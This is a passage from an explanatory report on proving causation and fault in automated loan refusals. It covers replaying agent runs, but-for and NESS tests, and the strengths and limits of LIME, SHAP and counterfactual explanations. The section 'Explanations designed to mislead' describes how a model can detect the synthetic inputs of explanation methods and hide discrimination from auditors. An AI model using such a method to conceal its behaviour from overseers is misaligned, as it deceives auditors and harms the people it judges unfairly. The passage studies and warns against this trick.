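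Randomness is another obstacle. A language model with its temperature setting at zero is supposed to choose the most likely next word every time, but the output of hosted models still varies. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) attributes this to rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. The paper therefore recommends reporting how often a replay matches the original instead of claiming to reproduce it. A model on the investigator's own machine can replay a decision exactly if it handles one request at a time and uses a fixed seed, the number from which software generates its random choices.

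A replay can also reach the same decision through different steps. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), an agent processed the same faulty record, a trade with a negative price, three times and quarantined it each time. In only one of the three runs did it call a tool that referred the problem to a person. Someone who compared only the decisions would call this a perfect replay, but the runs would provide conflicting evidence in a dispute about whether the system had alerted anyone.

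An investigator may want to restart a 30-step agent run partway through. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses this approach to test how well AI reviewers diagnose failed agents. The reviewer picks one step and proposes a different action. The software restores the situation just before that step, substitutes the new action and lets the agent continue. It repeats this several times and counts how often the agent completes the task. A success shows that a different action at that step could have rescued the task, but the original mistake may have happened earlier, since a good decision at step 20 may repair a mistake made at step 5.

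### Two but-for causes of one refusal

The lender's formula has no randomness, so the expert reproduces the score of 0.73 exactly. The expert then replaces the wrong debt figure with the true one:

0.60 + 0.05 × 5 − 0.04 × 1 = 0.81

This score is above 0.80, so the lender would have approved the loan. Next, the expert restores the wrong figure and lowers the threshold to 0.70, as the provider recommended. The score is 0.73 again, which is now high enough, so the lender would have approved the loan despite the error.

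The wrong figure and the higher threshold are therefore both but-for causes, because neither would have led to a refusal without the other. The size of each change does not measure how careless anyone was, so it would be a mistake to hold the error 44% responsible because it lowered the score by 0.08 and the lender raised the threshold by 0.10.

Finding a but-for cause also does not establish a breach of duty. The claimant must show that the defendant's wrongful conduct was a cause of the injury (Robertson, 2009), so the replay has to compare what the lender did with what a careful lender would have done. If a careful lender could have chosen any threshold between 0.70 and 0.80, this lender did nothing wrong by choosing 0.80. If instead 0.80 was carelessly high and 0.75 was the highest justifiable threshold, a threshold of 0.75 would still have excluded an applicant with a score of 0.73,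 so the carelessness did not change the outcome.

The debt figure raises the same problem in a less obvious way. The replay proves that the error caused the refusal, but the applicant's complaint against the lender is that it failed to check the figure. The expert cannot find out what a check would have revealed by running the model. If the lender had asked the supplier, the supplier might have just repeated that the debt was $30,000, but a recent statement from the applicant would probably have revealed the mistake. The applicant needs evidence about which checks were available, what they cost and how other lenders use them.

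### When another rule would have refused the loan anyway

Suppose the lender also refuses anyone who has been in their job for less than a year, and the applicant started theirs eight months ago.

| Debt figure | One-year rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 (wrong) | Applies | Refused on both grounds |
| $10,000 (true) | Applies | Refused under the rule, despite a score of 0.81 |
| $30,000 (wrong) | Removed | Refused, because the score is 0.73 |
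| $10,000 (true) | Removed | Approved |

Correcting only the error or changing only the rule leaves the refusal in place. An investigator who followed only the usual procedure would reach the absurd conclusion that neither had caused the refusal. Investigators therefore need to test combinations of changes too, at least when the records show more than one ground for refusal.

Courts faced this problem long before computers. In the American case *Anderson v. Minneapolis* (1920), a fire for which a railway was responsible merged with another fire and burned the claimant's property. If either fire alone would have done the damage, neither counts as a cause under the but-for test. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2022), a health law centre at Harvard, the case has long stood for the principle that a wrongdoer can be liable even if something else would have been enough to cause the same harm.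 Section 27 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, adopts this rule for physical harm. A refused applicant would have to persuade a court to extend it to financial loss.

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a more general test, known as NESS. Under this test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a group of conditions that were together enough to produce the result. The wrong debt figure, the applicant's income, the formula and the 0.80 threshold were together enough for a refusal, even without the one-year rule. With the true debt figure, they would not have been enough, so the wrong figure is a cause. The one-year rule is also a cause, because it and the applicant's eight months of employment form another sufficient set.

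Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept the test, as do a growing number of courts that know about it. But Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, fears that the Restatement's version, which refers to "causal sets", could lead courts to find causation when a defendant's conduct was neither a but-for cause nor enough to cause the harm.

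The order in which the software ran its checks can also matter. Under NESS, a factor is not a cause if something else brought about the result first. Neyers (2004), in *Loss of a Chance et al*, a message to a lawyers' discussion list, gives the example of a poisoner whose victim is shot before the poison takes effect. The poisoner did not cause the death, although the poison would have killed. Likewise, if the lender's software applied the one-year rule first and stopped, the model never used the debt figure, so the error did not cause the refusal. If the software calculated the score first and stopped, the error caused the refusal and the rule did not. If it always ran both checks before refusing, the error and the rule were both causes. A score of 0.73 in the log proves that the model ran, but the log also has to show whether the software applied the rule.

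It seems odd that a claim could depend on which check a programmer chose to run first. The applicant may also win little by proving causation, since the lender will say that it was entitled to have a one-year rule and would have refused the loan anyway. Sebok (2024), in *Damages*, discusses a draft of the Restatement's volume on remedies. The draft takes no position on damages when a wrongful cause and an innocent one produce the same harm at the same time. Its drafters saw a conflict between the principle that wrongdoers should repair the harm they cause and the principle that they should not have to leave people better off than they would otherwise have been.

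The applicant has a stronger claim for losses after the first four months. By then they would have been in the job for a year, and the rule would no longer have blocked the loan. If they applied again and the lender still had the wrong debt figure, the error would be a but-for cause of the second refusal.

### A system that does not always give the same answer

Suppose the lender uses a language model instead of a formula, and has no one-year rule. The model reads the whole application and recommends approval or refusal, but its recommendation can vary when it reads the same application again. The expert runs the application 20 times with the wrong debt figure and gets 14 refusals, then runs it 20 times with the true figure and gets 6.

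As in the earlier example of a faulty data feed, the expert can estimate the share of refusals that would not have happened without the error:

(0.70 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 0.57

Of every 14 refusals with the wrong figure, about 6 would have happened anyway and 8 happened because of the error. Since 8 is 57% of 14, the error more likely than not caused the applicant's refusal.

This conclusion holds only if the replays use the same model version, settings and documents as the original decision, and the two sets of runs differ only in the debt figure. The second condition is easy to meet in a replay because the expert sets the figure. It would be much harder to meet in a comparison of past applicants, since people with large debts tend to differ from other people in many ways.

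The figure of 57% is exact only if the error never turns a would-be refusal into an approval. Without that assumption, the probability could be anywhere from 57% to 100%, according to the general limits derived in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021). The minimum exceeds 50% whenever the error more than doubles the rate of refusal. If the error raised the rate by only half, the probability that it caused a particular refusal might still be above 50%, but the rates alone would not be enough to prove it.

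American courts have used the same reasoning in claims about toxic substances. According to a comment in a draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2005), courts generally allow a jury to find causation if exposure to a substance more than doubles the risk of a disease. The comment also warns that group studies cannot identify which people the exposure made ill, and that the claimant may differ from the people in the study. Replay largely avoids the second problem, because the expert tests the applicant's own file, but not the first, because nobody can tell from the rates whether this refusal was one of the 8 or one of the 6.

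The probability that the model would have approved the application without the error also depends on whether we assume the same random draws as before or new ones. The range of 57% to 100% covers both cases. If the draws are the same, the probability could be anywhere in that range, and the approval rates alone cannot narrow it down. If the draws are new, the probability is 70%, the rate at which the model approves the application with the true figure.

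That sounds better for the applicant than a minimum of 57%, but imagining fresh choices can give silly results. Suppose the error had no effect, and the model refused 6 times in 20 with either figure. Fresh choices would still have led to approval 70% of the time, so anyone using this method would blame the error for a refusal it didn't cause. Assuming the same luck seems much closer to the but-for test. A lender that runs the model on its own computers and records the seed may be able to reproduce the original refusal and then change only the debt. This is still imperfect, because changing the figure can alter how the model uses every random number that follows.

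Twenty runs of each version are also too few for a precise answer. The error multiplied the refusal rate by about 2.3, but a standard 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 1.1 to 4.8. The corresponding share of refusals due to the error runs from about 11% to 79%. *Causality and Association* (2007) discusses the argument that courts should require the bottom of the interval, not just the estimate, to be above 2. If the rates stayed at 70% and 30%, the expert would need about 450 runs of each version to meet that standard.

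A civil court need not be so strict, and these 40 runs slightly favour the applicant. But rerunning software is much easier than finding more patients for a medical study, so a judge could reasonably ask why the expert stopped at 20.

### Dividing the fault

After the replay, the investigator knows which elements mattered and has to decide what their owners did wrong. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility. People have causal responsibility if they helped to bring something about, and role responsibility if their position gives them a task or duty. If they have legal liability, they can be punished or ordered to pay compensation. Moral responsibility concerns whether they acted freely and could have foreseen the consequences, and whether they deserve blame.

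Porter and colleagues apply these categories to an invented collision at sea. A crewless ship loses contact with its remote operator and switches to autonomous control. Salt on its cameras prevents the software from identifying another vessel in time, and several people die. The operator's failure to steer away was part of the chain of events, but the operator could not have steered the ship without a connection. The owner could have had the cameras cleaned, and the manufacturer could have decided that the ship was not ready. Their conduct therefore deserves more attention than the operator's, even though it came earlier.

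A similar examination of the loan would look for different failings in each party.

| Party | What it controlled | What might show a lack of care |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | The debt figure | It confused two people's files or ignored an earlier correction |
| Lender | Checks on the figure, the threshold and the reviewer's working conditions | It knew that the supplier made frequent mistakes, or had no reason for choosing 0.80 |
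| Provider | The formula and the instructions | It knew that small errors in debt often changed decisions but did not warn lenders |
| Reviewer | The final confirmation | The reviewer saw a statement showing a debt of $10,000 and ignored it |

On the facts so far, the provider has the best defence. Its formula worked as intended, and the lender would have approved the loan if it had used the recommended threshold. The supplier made the original mistake but may owe the applicant no duty of care, as Equifax owed none to Smeaton. The lender is therefore the most natural defendant, though it too might deny owing a duty.

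If the supplier and the lender were both legally at fault for the same loss, English law would usually let the applicant recover the full amount from either, and the one that paid could seek a contribution from the other. Many American states instead make each defendant pay only its own percentage, as in the Florida case, where the jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla. A replay cannot produce these percentages, because they are judgments about conduct.

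Sometimes the replay cannot show whose mistake caused the harm. The supplier might insist that it sent the right figure, and the lender that it stored whatever it received. A rule in the American Law Institute's draft would help in a comparable case involving physical harm. The defendants must disprove causation if the claimant sues everyone involved, proves that they all acted wrongfully and exposed the claimant to the risk, and cannot reasonably be expected to prove which of them caused the harm. In medicine, *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022) goes further and considers treating the organisations behind a diagnostic system as a single enterprise. That would spare patients a difficult investigation, but it might make a careful company pay for a careless partner's mistakes.

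### Mistakes that the user could not have foreseen

The lender could have checked the debt figure without understanding the model. The case would be harder if all the inputs were right and the model had given a bad score for an obscure reason. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, argues that negligence law will often fail to compensate people for mistakes of that kind. Selbst is mainly concerned with medicine, financial advice, data security and driving, and considers lending mostly outside negligence law.

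The argument assumes that someone can breach a duty of care only if some level of care would have avoided the harm. Many AI tools are useful because they find patterns that people cannot see, so a doctor who receives an unexpected recommendation from one may have no sound basis for accepting or rejecting it. The court can then ask only whether it was reasonable to use the tool at all. If it was, the doctor is liable for either none of the tool's undetectable mistakes or all of them, and liability for all of them would in effect be strict liability.

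Selbst does not claim that these mistakes are unforeseeable in the traditional legal sense, since everyone knows that a diagnostic tool will sometimes be wrong and that patients may suffer. But the doctor cannot tell which recommendations are wrong in time to do anything about them. Selbst also accepts that users can sometimes spot a mistake if they can see how the model works. For example, one model for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risks, probably because those patients had received faster treatment. A doctor who could see that pattern might be negligent to follow the model's rating. Users may also learn from experience where a tool tends to fail.

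The argument is strongest for an individual user facing a single recommendation. It is weaker for the organisation that chose the tool, which can test it on past cases, monitor its results and stop using it. It also does little to excuse developers. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) argues that developers of autonomous agents should not escape liability merely because the exact path to an injury was new or obscure. Abungu would give courts clear rules on when developers owe a duty of care, and have them examine the detailed facts when they decide breach and legal causation. Selbst thought that even the type of harm might become harder to foresee if AI systems became more versatile and autonomous, a concern that agents have since made more pressing.

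### Reviewers who take the blame

The person nearest to the decision is often the easiest to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such people "moral crumple zones", because they absorb the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Porter and colleagues cite as an example the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators also documented engineering failures, but prosecutors did not charge Uber, so the driver alone bore criminal liability.

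Selbst points out that people are bad at watching a machine for long periods and then suddenly taking over. Courts could demand exceptional concentration from them, which would make many ordinary people negligent, or ask only for what an average person can manage, which would leave more victims without compensation. This dilemma is less severe if the court also examines the employer that designed the job.

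In a civil claim, the lender will usually have to pay for its reviewer's negligence, because employers are generally liable for their employees' carelessness in the course of their work. A finding against the reviewer might therefore leave the applicant no worse off. But the reviewer could lose their job, and the finding could draw attention away from the lender's own failings, such as allowing 90 seconds for each application.

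Porter and colleagues suggest asking whether a person's task was clear, suited to the circumstances, achievable and compatible with their other duties. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane (2026) suggests that courts considering foreseeability should also ask whether a person could override the system. A reviewer may be formally allowed to override it but lack the time or information to do so.

An investigator could test this by replaying the human part of the decision. They could mix the same screen in with ordinary applications and give 20 other reviewers 90 seconds for each. If 15 of them noticed the wrong debt figure, the original reviewer was probably careless. If only one did, the lender had given its reviewer a task that hardly anyone could perform. The test would be somewhat unfair to the original reviewer, since people tend to pay closer attention when they know someone is watching.

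## What explanation methods report about a decision

A replay can prove that a different debt figure would have reversed the refusal, but only if someone thinks to change that figure, which is easy when the model has two inputs and much harder when it has 200. Explanation methods help by running the model on many altered versions of an application and summarising which inputs made a difference. The best known are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. In their general forms, they only require the user to be able to submit inputs and see results, so both the provider and an outside expert can use them.

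### LIME: a simple formula for one neighbourhood

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply among applications that closely resemble the one in question. The software works as follows:

1. It creates thousands of altered copies of the application.
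2. It runs the model on each copy and records the score.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
4. It fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the results.

The weights in the simple formula are the explanation. In symbols, LIME chooses the formula g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the model, L measures how badly g reproduces the model's scores, π makes nearby copies count for more, and Ω penalises complicated formulas.

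The lender's formula in the loan example is a weighted sum. If LIME varies income and debt as plain numbers, it will recover the original weights of 0.05 for each $10,000 of income and −0.04 for each $10,000 of debt. These weights would be the same for every applicant, so they would correctly describe the model without showing how this applicant differed from others.

LIME is more useful when a model has a flaw that its accuracy score doesn't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a model that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The model was 94% accurate on test data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

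Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model's score changes erratically even among very similar applications, there may be no simple formula that fits. The software can measure how well its formula fits and report this to the user. Someone also has to decide how similar applications must be to be included, because including less similar ones can change the formula's weights.

### SHAP: dividing the score among the inputs

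SHAP compares one score with the average score of a comparison group and divides the difference among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted it from a game theory method for sharing a team's winnings among its players. The calculation starts with the group's average score, which is the best guess when nothing is known about the applicant. It then fills in the applicant's details one at a time and records how much each one changes the average. Because the size of a change can depend on which details are already filled in, SHAP averages each detail's changes over every possible order.

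For input j, out of n inputs in all, the formula is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs other than j, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have values from the comparison group. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

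Suppose the comparison group is the general population, with an average income of $60,000 and average debt of $20,000. The applicant has an income of $50,000 and recorded debt of $30,000.

| Details filled in | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.82 |
| Income only | 0.77 |
| Debt only | 0.78 |
| Both | 0.73 |

Filling in the income lowers the average by 0.05 whether it comes first (0.82 to 0.77) or second (0.78 to 0.73), so its SHAP value is −0.05. The value for debt is −0.04 in either order. Together they account for the whole difference between 0.82 and 0.73. For a weighted sum like this one, each value can be calculated more quickly by multiplying the input's weight by the applicant's distance from the group's average for that input. This shortcut rarely works for other models. Because 20 inputs have more than a million sets, software usually estimates the values or uses a quicker method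 designed for one type of model.

Now suppose the lender compares the applicant with the people it approved, who also earn $60,000 on average but owe only $10,000.

| Comparison group | Average score | SHAP value for income | SHAP value for debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 0.82 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Approved applicants | 0.86 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

Income was the bigger problem in the first comparison and debt in the second, though the applicant, the model and the decision were the same. A lender could honestly tell the applicant that the main reason was low income or high debt, depending on which comparison group it had chosen.

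Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that give each input a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have three desirable properties: the numbers add up to the score, an absent input gets zero, and an input's number doesn't fall if the model changes to give that input more influence. The proof applies only after someone has decided how to treat a missing input, so it doesn't establish which comparison group is right.

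Neither set of values shows that the debt figure was wrong, because SHAP takes the recorded inputs as given. With the true debt of $10,000, debt would have a value of +0.04 in the comparison with the general population, in the applicant's favour. SHAP also explains the score of 0.73, not the refusal, so the values would be the same if the lender had used the recommended threshold of 0.70 and approved the loan.

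### Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation depends on the decision threshold, since it describes a change that would have produced a different outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving such an explanation to everyone affected by an automated decision. In their example, a person with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan but would have got it with £45,000.

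The invented case has two simple counterfactuals: a debt of $12,500 with the income unchanged, or an income of $64,000 with the debt unchanged.

For a complicated model, software has to search for the answer. It looks for an altered application x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part measures how far the new score f(x′) is from the desired score y′. The second measures the distance between the altered application, x′, and the original, x. The software raises λ until the new score is close enough to y′.

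The distance measure strongly affects which changes an explanation reports. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, then looked for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. One student had an earlier grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. The simplest measure lowered the grade average to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score. A measure adjusted for how much each input normally varies left the grade average at 3.1 and lowered the exam score to 34. For another student, the simplest measure produced a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible.

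The lender has the same choice of how to measure distance. In dollars, the income counterfactual is closer, because it needs a change of $14,000 and the debt counterfactual needs $17,500. But if debts typically vary by $20,000 and incomes by $10,000, the debt counterfactual is closer relative to typical variation, because the debt change is about 0.9 times the usual amount and the income change is 1.4 times.

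Wachter and colleagues list checking for inaccurate data as one use of counterfactuals. An applicant who knew what they owed would spot the mistaken figure in a letter contrasting a debt of $30,000 with one of $12,500, but a letter about income would not reveal it. Whether the applicant discovers the mistake could therefore depend on a technical setting that nobody chose with that in mind.

Counterfactuals can also provide evidence of discrimination, but they can't rule it out. For the Black students in the published examples, the search changed their race as well as their exam score, which showed that the network was using race. Race may still have affected a decision when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because each counterfactual covers only some of the inputs that mattered.

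### Models that people can read directly

Some computer scientists think lenders and courts should not need these methods. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for models simple enough to read directly, such as a short list of rules or a weighted sum of a few inputs. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. By that definition, the lender's formula is a black box to the applicant because it is secret, even though the arithmetic is simple.

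Rudin's main objection is that a post-hoc explanation of a complicated model must sometimes be wrong. If it always matched the model, the lender could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person reading it can't tell which ones.

Even an explanation that predicts a model's results well may describe the wrong process. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple approximation of COMPAS, the risk-scoring program in the Loomis case. Their approximation used race, and they accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. The approximation was therefore poor evidence of which inputs COMPAS used, though the program's scores could still be unfair.

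COMPAS is also Rudin's example of unnecessary complexity. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, yet three rules based on age and past crimes predict new arrests about equally well. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of the completed forms will contain at least one mistake. A model with fewer inputs leaves fewer chances for errors like the wrong debt figure. Rudin thinks companies prefer complicated models partly because it is hard to charge for three rules that anyone can copy.

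A later review, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), repeats Rudin's proposed remedy, which is that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects someone's life unless they can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate.

The usual argument for complicated models is that they are more accurate. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data arranged in meaningful columns such as income and debt, where the difference in accuracy is often insignificant. This seems slightly too strong for credit scoring. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that, in a decade of comparisons, models combining many decision trees have beaten logistic regression, a standard readable model, by a margin that is "material but not overwhelming". A bank with millions of customers might care a great deal about such a margin.

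However, these comparisons usually test the models on fixed data, and Rudin argues that people improve their data when they can see how a model uses it. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while reading the results and correcting the data improved it much more. Lenders may therefore lose less accuracy by using a readable model than the comparisons suggest. But a readable model would not have prevented this refusal, because the debt figure was wrong, not the formula.

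### When an explanation is informative

Rudin's claim that explanations are unreliable for complicated models now has some mathematical support. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) study what an explanation lets a person rule out that the decision alone does not.

Their definition starts with what the person knows about the type of model, for example that it is a decision tree. Many models of that type would give this applicant a score of 0.73. Only some of them would also produce the same explanation. Now pick a random sample of other people and list every combination of scores that the models could give them. The explanation is informative if there is some chance that it shortens this list:

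Pr( F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S ) > 0

Here S is the random sample, F_predict is the set of models that agree with the applicant's score, F_explain is the set of those models that also agree with the explanation, and ⊊ means that the list for F_explain is strictly shorter than the list for F_predict.

A single explanation can be enough for an applicant to work out the entire loan formula. Suppose the applicant knows the population averages and knows that the score is a weighted sum of income and debt plus a constant. Their income is one unit ($10,000) below average and has a SHAP value of −0.05, so the weight on income must be 0.05. Their debt is one unit above average and has a SHAP value of −0.04, so its weight is −0.04. From their score of 0.73, they can then calculate that the constant is 0.60. With the full formula, they could calculate anyone's score from that person's income and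 debt.

Suppose instead that the applicant knows only that the model is a decision tree, which scores people using a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. If the number of questions (the tree's depth) is unlimited, the tree can include a separate exception for each person. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the overall average score and on the scores of real or imaginary people who share at least one exact value with the applicant. Someone could therefore redesign the tree to give any finite list of other people any scores without changing this applicant's score or SHAP values, so the explanation gives the applicant no information about how the model treats those people.

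Günther and colleagues prove similar results for several methods, including gradient explanations and anchors. A gradient explanation gives how steeply the score rises or falls as each input changes slightly. An anchor is a rule, such as "debt above $25,000 and income below $55,000", together with the share of people meeting the rule who get the same decision as the applicant.

| Method | Uninformative for | Informative if |
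|---|---|---|
| Gradients | All smoothly varying (differentiable) models, even with a limit on steepness; all polynomials | Both the steepness and how fast it can change have limits; or the polynomials have limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth, and sums of such trees that each use one input | The trees have a maximum depth |
| Anchors with some exceptions | Decision trees of any depth | The trees have a maximum depth, or the rule has no exceptions |
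| Counterfactuals that may not be the nearest | Decision trees of any depth; all continuous models | The trees have a maximum depth; or the score can change only so fast and the explanation includes the counterfactual's score |
| Counterfactuals that are certainly the nearest | None of the types above | Always, for the types above |

The last two rows differ because, if a counterfactual is guaranteed to be the closest one, we also know that anyone closer to the applicant than it is gets the same decision as the applicant. Practical software rarely guarantees this, since it stops when it finds a reasonably close counterfactual.

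Günther and colleagues prove no theorem specifically about LIME, but they treat it as a relative of gradient explanations, and many of their negative results extend to anything that can be calculated from a gradient alone. Gradients fail because tiny ripples in a model's output can change them completely. A model could stay within 0.001 of the lender's formula for every applicant and still have almost any slope at a given point. LIME is less affected because it averages over a neighbourhood.

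For the same unrestricted types of model, any finite number of explanations is as uninformative as one. For anchors, this assumes that the rules do not overlap.

These are worst-case results about what a person can rule out with certainty. They don't show that a typical bank's model makes a separate exception for each customer, or that explanations are useless for finding bugs. They cover only tabular data (data arranged in columns), not text or language models. Most of the theorems also assume that two people almost never share an exact input value, but credit files are full of categories that many people share, such as "homeowner".

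The positive results are modest too. A tree that reaches each answer through at most ten yes-or-no questions can give at most 1,024 different answers, and the proof that SHAP is informative for such trees relies on a sample of about that many people. An explanation counts as informative even if it rules out only one improbable combination of 1,024 scores, so Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

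An uninformative counterfactual can still be true. If the software reports that the model would approve this applicant with a debt of $12,500, anyone with the model can check this by rerunning the decision with that figure. The theorems apply to the further assumption that a debt of $12,000 would also be enough, or that the lender would treat a similar applicant the same way.

### Methods that disagree

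Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One recalled that a bankruptcy had counted towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

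The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. They checked whether the methods picked the same top inputs, ranked them in the same order, and agreed on whether each input raised or lowered the score. The methods generally disagreed more on German credit data, which had 20 inputs, than on COMPAS data, which had seven. Disagreement for neural networks was similar to that for logistic regression, or worse. In an online study, people who work with these methods described how they would choose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

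Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In the loan example, LIME gives income the larger weight, while SHAP with approved applicants as the comparison group gives debt the larger share. Both are correct, because LIME reports how much the score changes per $10,000, while SHAP also accounts for how far the applicant is from the comparison group. Each side in a lawsuit could therefore pick the method that suits it, and a judge would have no obvious way to choose between them.

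*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This would reduce disputes, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

Other researchers have measured how stable explanations are. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) tested three methods on a neural network that used census data. LIME scored about 18 and SHAP about 14 for robustness, where scores below 50 indicate high instability. DeepLIFT, which uses the network's internal workings, scored 85. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) used a different index and models built from decision trees, and found SHAP more stable than LIME. Its LIME scores for German credit data ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 depending on the type of model. An expert who testifies that an explanation is stable should therefore specify the model and the measure.

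*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (November 2026) lists several of these weaknesses as established. LIME's results depend on which altered copies of the input it randomly generates, and SHAP's depend on how the data are coded, such as whether age is entered as a number or an age band. Someone who receives only the explanation cannot tell whether a difference comes from the model or from the sampling or coding.

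### Explanations designed to mislead

A dishonest company could exploit these weaknesses. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided purely by race or, for German credit data, by gender, and showed that such a model could discriminate against real people while its LIME and SHAP explanations looked harmless. Both methods test the model on artificial applications, which often look unlike real ones, so a model can be built to detect them and decide them differently. An artificial application may, for example, combine one person's income with another's debts in a way no lender has ever seen.

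Later work has found limits to what any post-hoc explanation can guarantee. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, reports proofs that a company can disguise an unfair model from an auditor who relies on explanations and does not inspect the model itself, even if its decisions are public. It adds that auditing explanations can still be useful in practice.

The best protection is probably to compare explanations with other evidence. A model that discriminates must still do so when it processes real applications, so its decisions on them can reveal the discrimination. Wachter and colleagues favour counterfactuals, but they think large-scale statistics are likely to be better than explanations of individual decisions for finding systematic bias.

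### Explanation cards

Even an honest explanation can mislead someone who reads too much into it. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue that providers should state how far each explanation can be relied on. Their proposed explanation card contains the usual explanation, the circumstances in which it holds, and a plain description of what the reader may and may not conclude from it.

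A hypothetical loan applicant is 32, earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in the bank. The lender refuses the loan and suggests increasing the balance to $14,000, so the applicant plans to save $5,000 a year for two years. This plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would be at least as good, and that the advice will still hold when the applicant is 34 and earning more. With a complicated model, either assumption could be false.

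The example of a finished card comes from a decision tree trained on real German credit data. The applicant has no savings, and the advice on the card is to open a savings account and put 100 Deutsche Marks in it. The advice holds for any larger amount, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans do not affect the advice, but a change of job or in the number of dependants might. According to the card, the same reason and advice apply to similar applicants under 26.5 years old who have no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings.

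The warning about the checking account is useful because few people would expect opening one to endanger a loan. It also gives an investigator something to ask the lender about. A counterfactual without the warning would have covered only the savings.

Günther and colleagues prove that, for continuous models, a counterfactual is informative only if it comes with a region, around either the counterfactual or the original application, in which it continues to hold. A promise that more savings would never hurt is not enough by itself. A region of any size makes the counterfactual informative, but a very small region might have no practical use, so the card has to state its size.

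SHAP values are harder to summarize on a card. In one of the researchers' medical examples, the SHAP values for age rose with age among similar patients, yet the model's predicted risk for one of those patients fell as the researchers raised the patient's age. The SHAP values for other inputs had changed at the same time and outweighed the increase in the value for age. The researchers' SHAP card therefore plots the largest and smallest changes in the prediction among a patient's 50 nearest neighbours. If the two lines are far apart, the doctor should not use the SHAP values to predict what a change in age would do.

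There is still little evidence for cards. Günther and colleagues have left user studies to future work, so nobody yet knows whether applicants would understand the cards or draw fewer wrong conclusions. The credit card was also relatively easy to produce, because a decision tree divides applicants into regions with exact boundaries that software can read off. Models that combine hundreds of trees have far more complicated boundaries, and people need the most help with these models. The SHAP card covers such a model, but its limits come from a sample of 50 neighbours and are not guaranteed to hold for everyone in the region.

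The invented lender could easily write a card stating that reducing the debt to $12,500 would secure approval as long as the applicant's income did not fall below $50,000, and that reducing it further would do no harm. The card could add that the same $17,500 reduction would work for any refused applicant who owed at least that much and had a score of 0.73 or more. These statements would be true, but the card would still rely on the mistaken debt figure of $30,000. The lender would have to add the recorded figure and its source to expose the mistake, and the published examples include neither.

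## Whether an explanation answers the legal question

An accurate explanation of the loan refusal may still not reveal that the debt figure was wrong. Whether it would satisfy the law depends on what the law entitles people to know. *Impact of Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning* (Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues, 2020) identifies four amounts of information that European laws on private decisions require: the main features a model used, all the features, how the model combined them, or the whole model. None of the laws it lists mentions a method such as SHAP or LIME.

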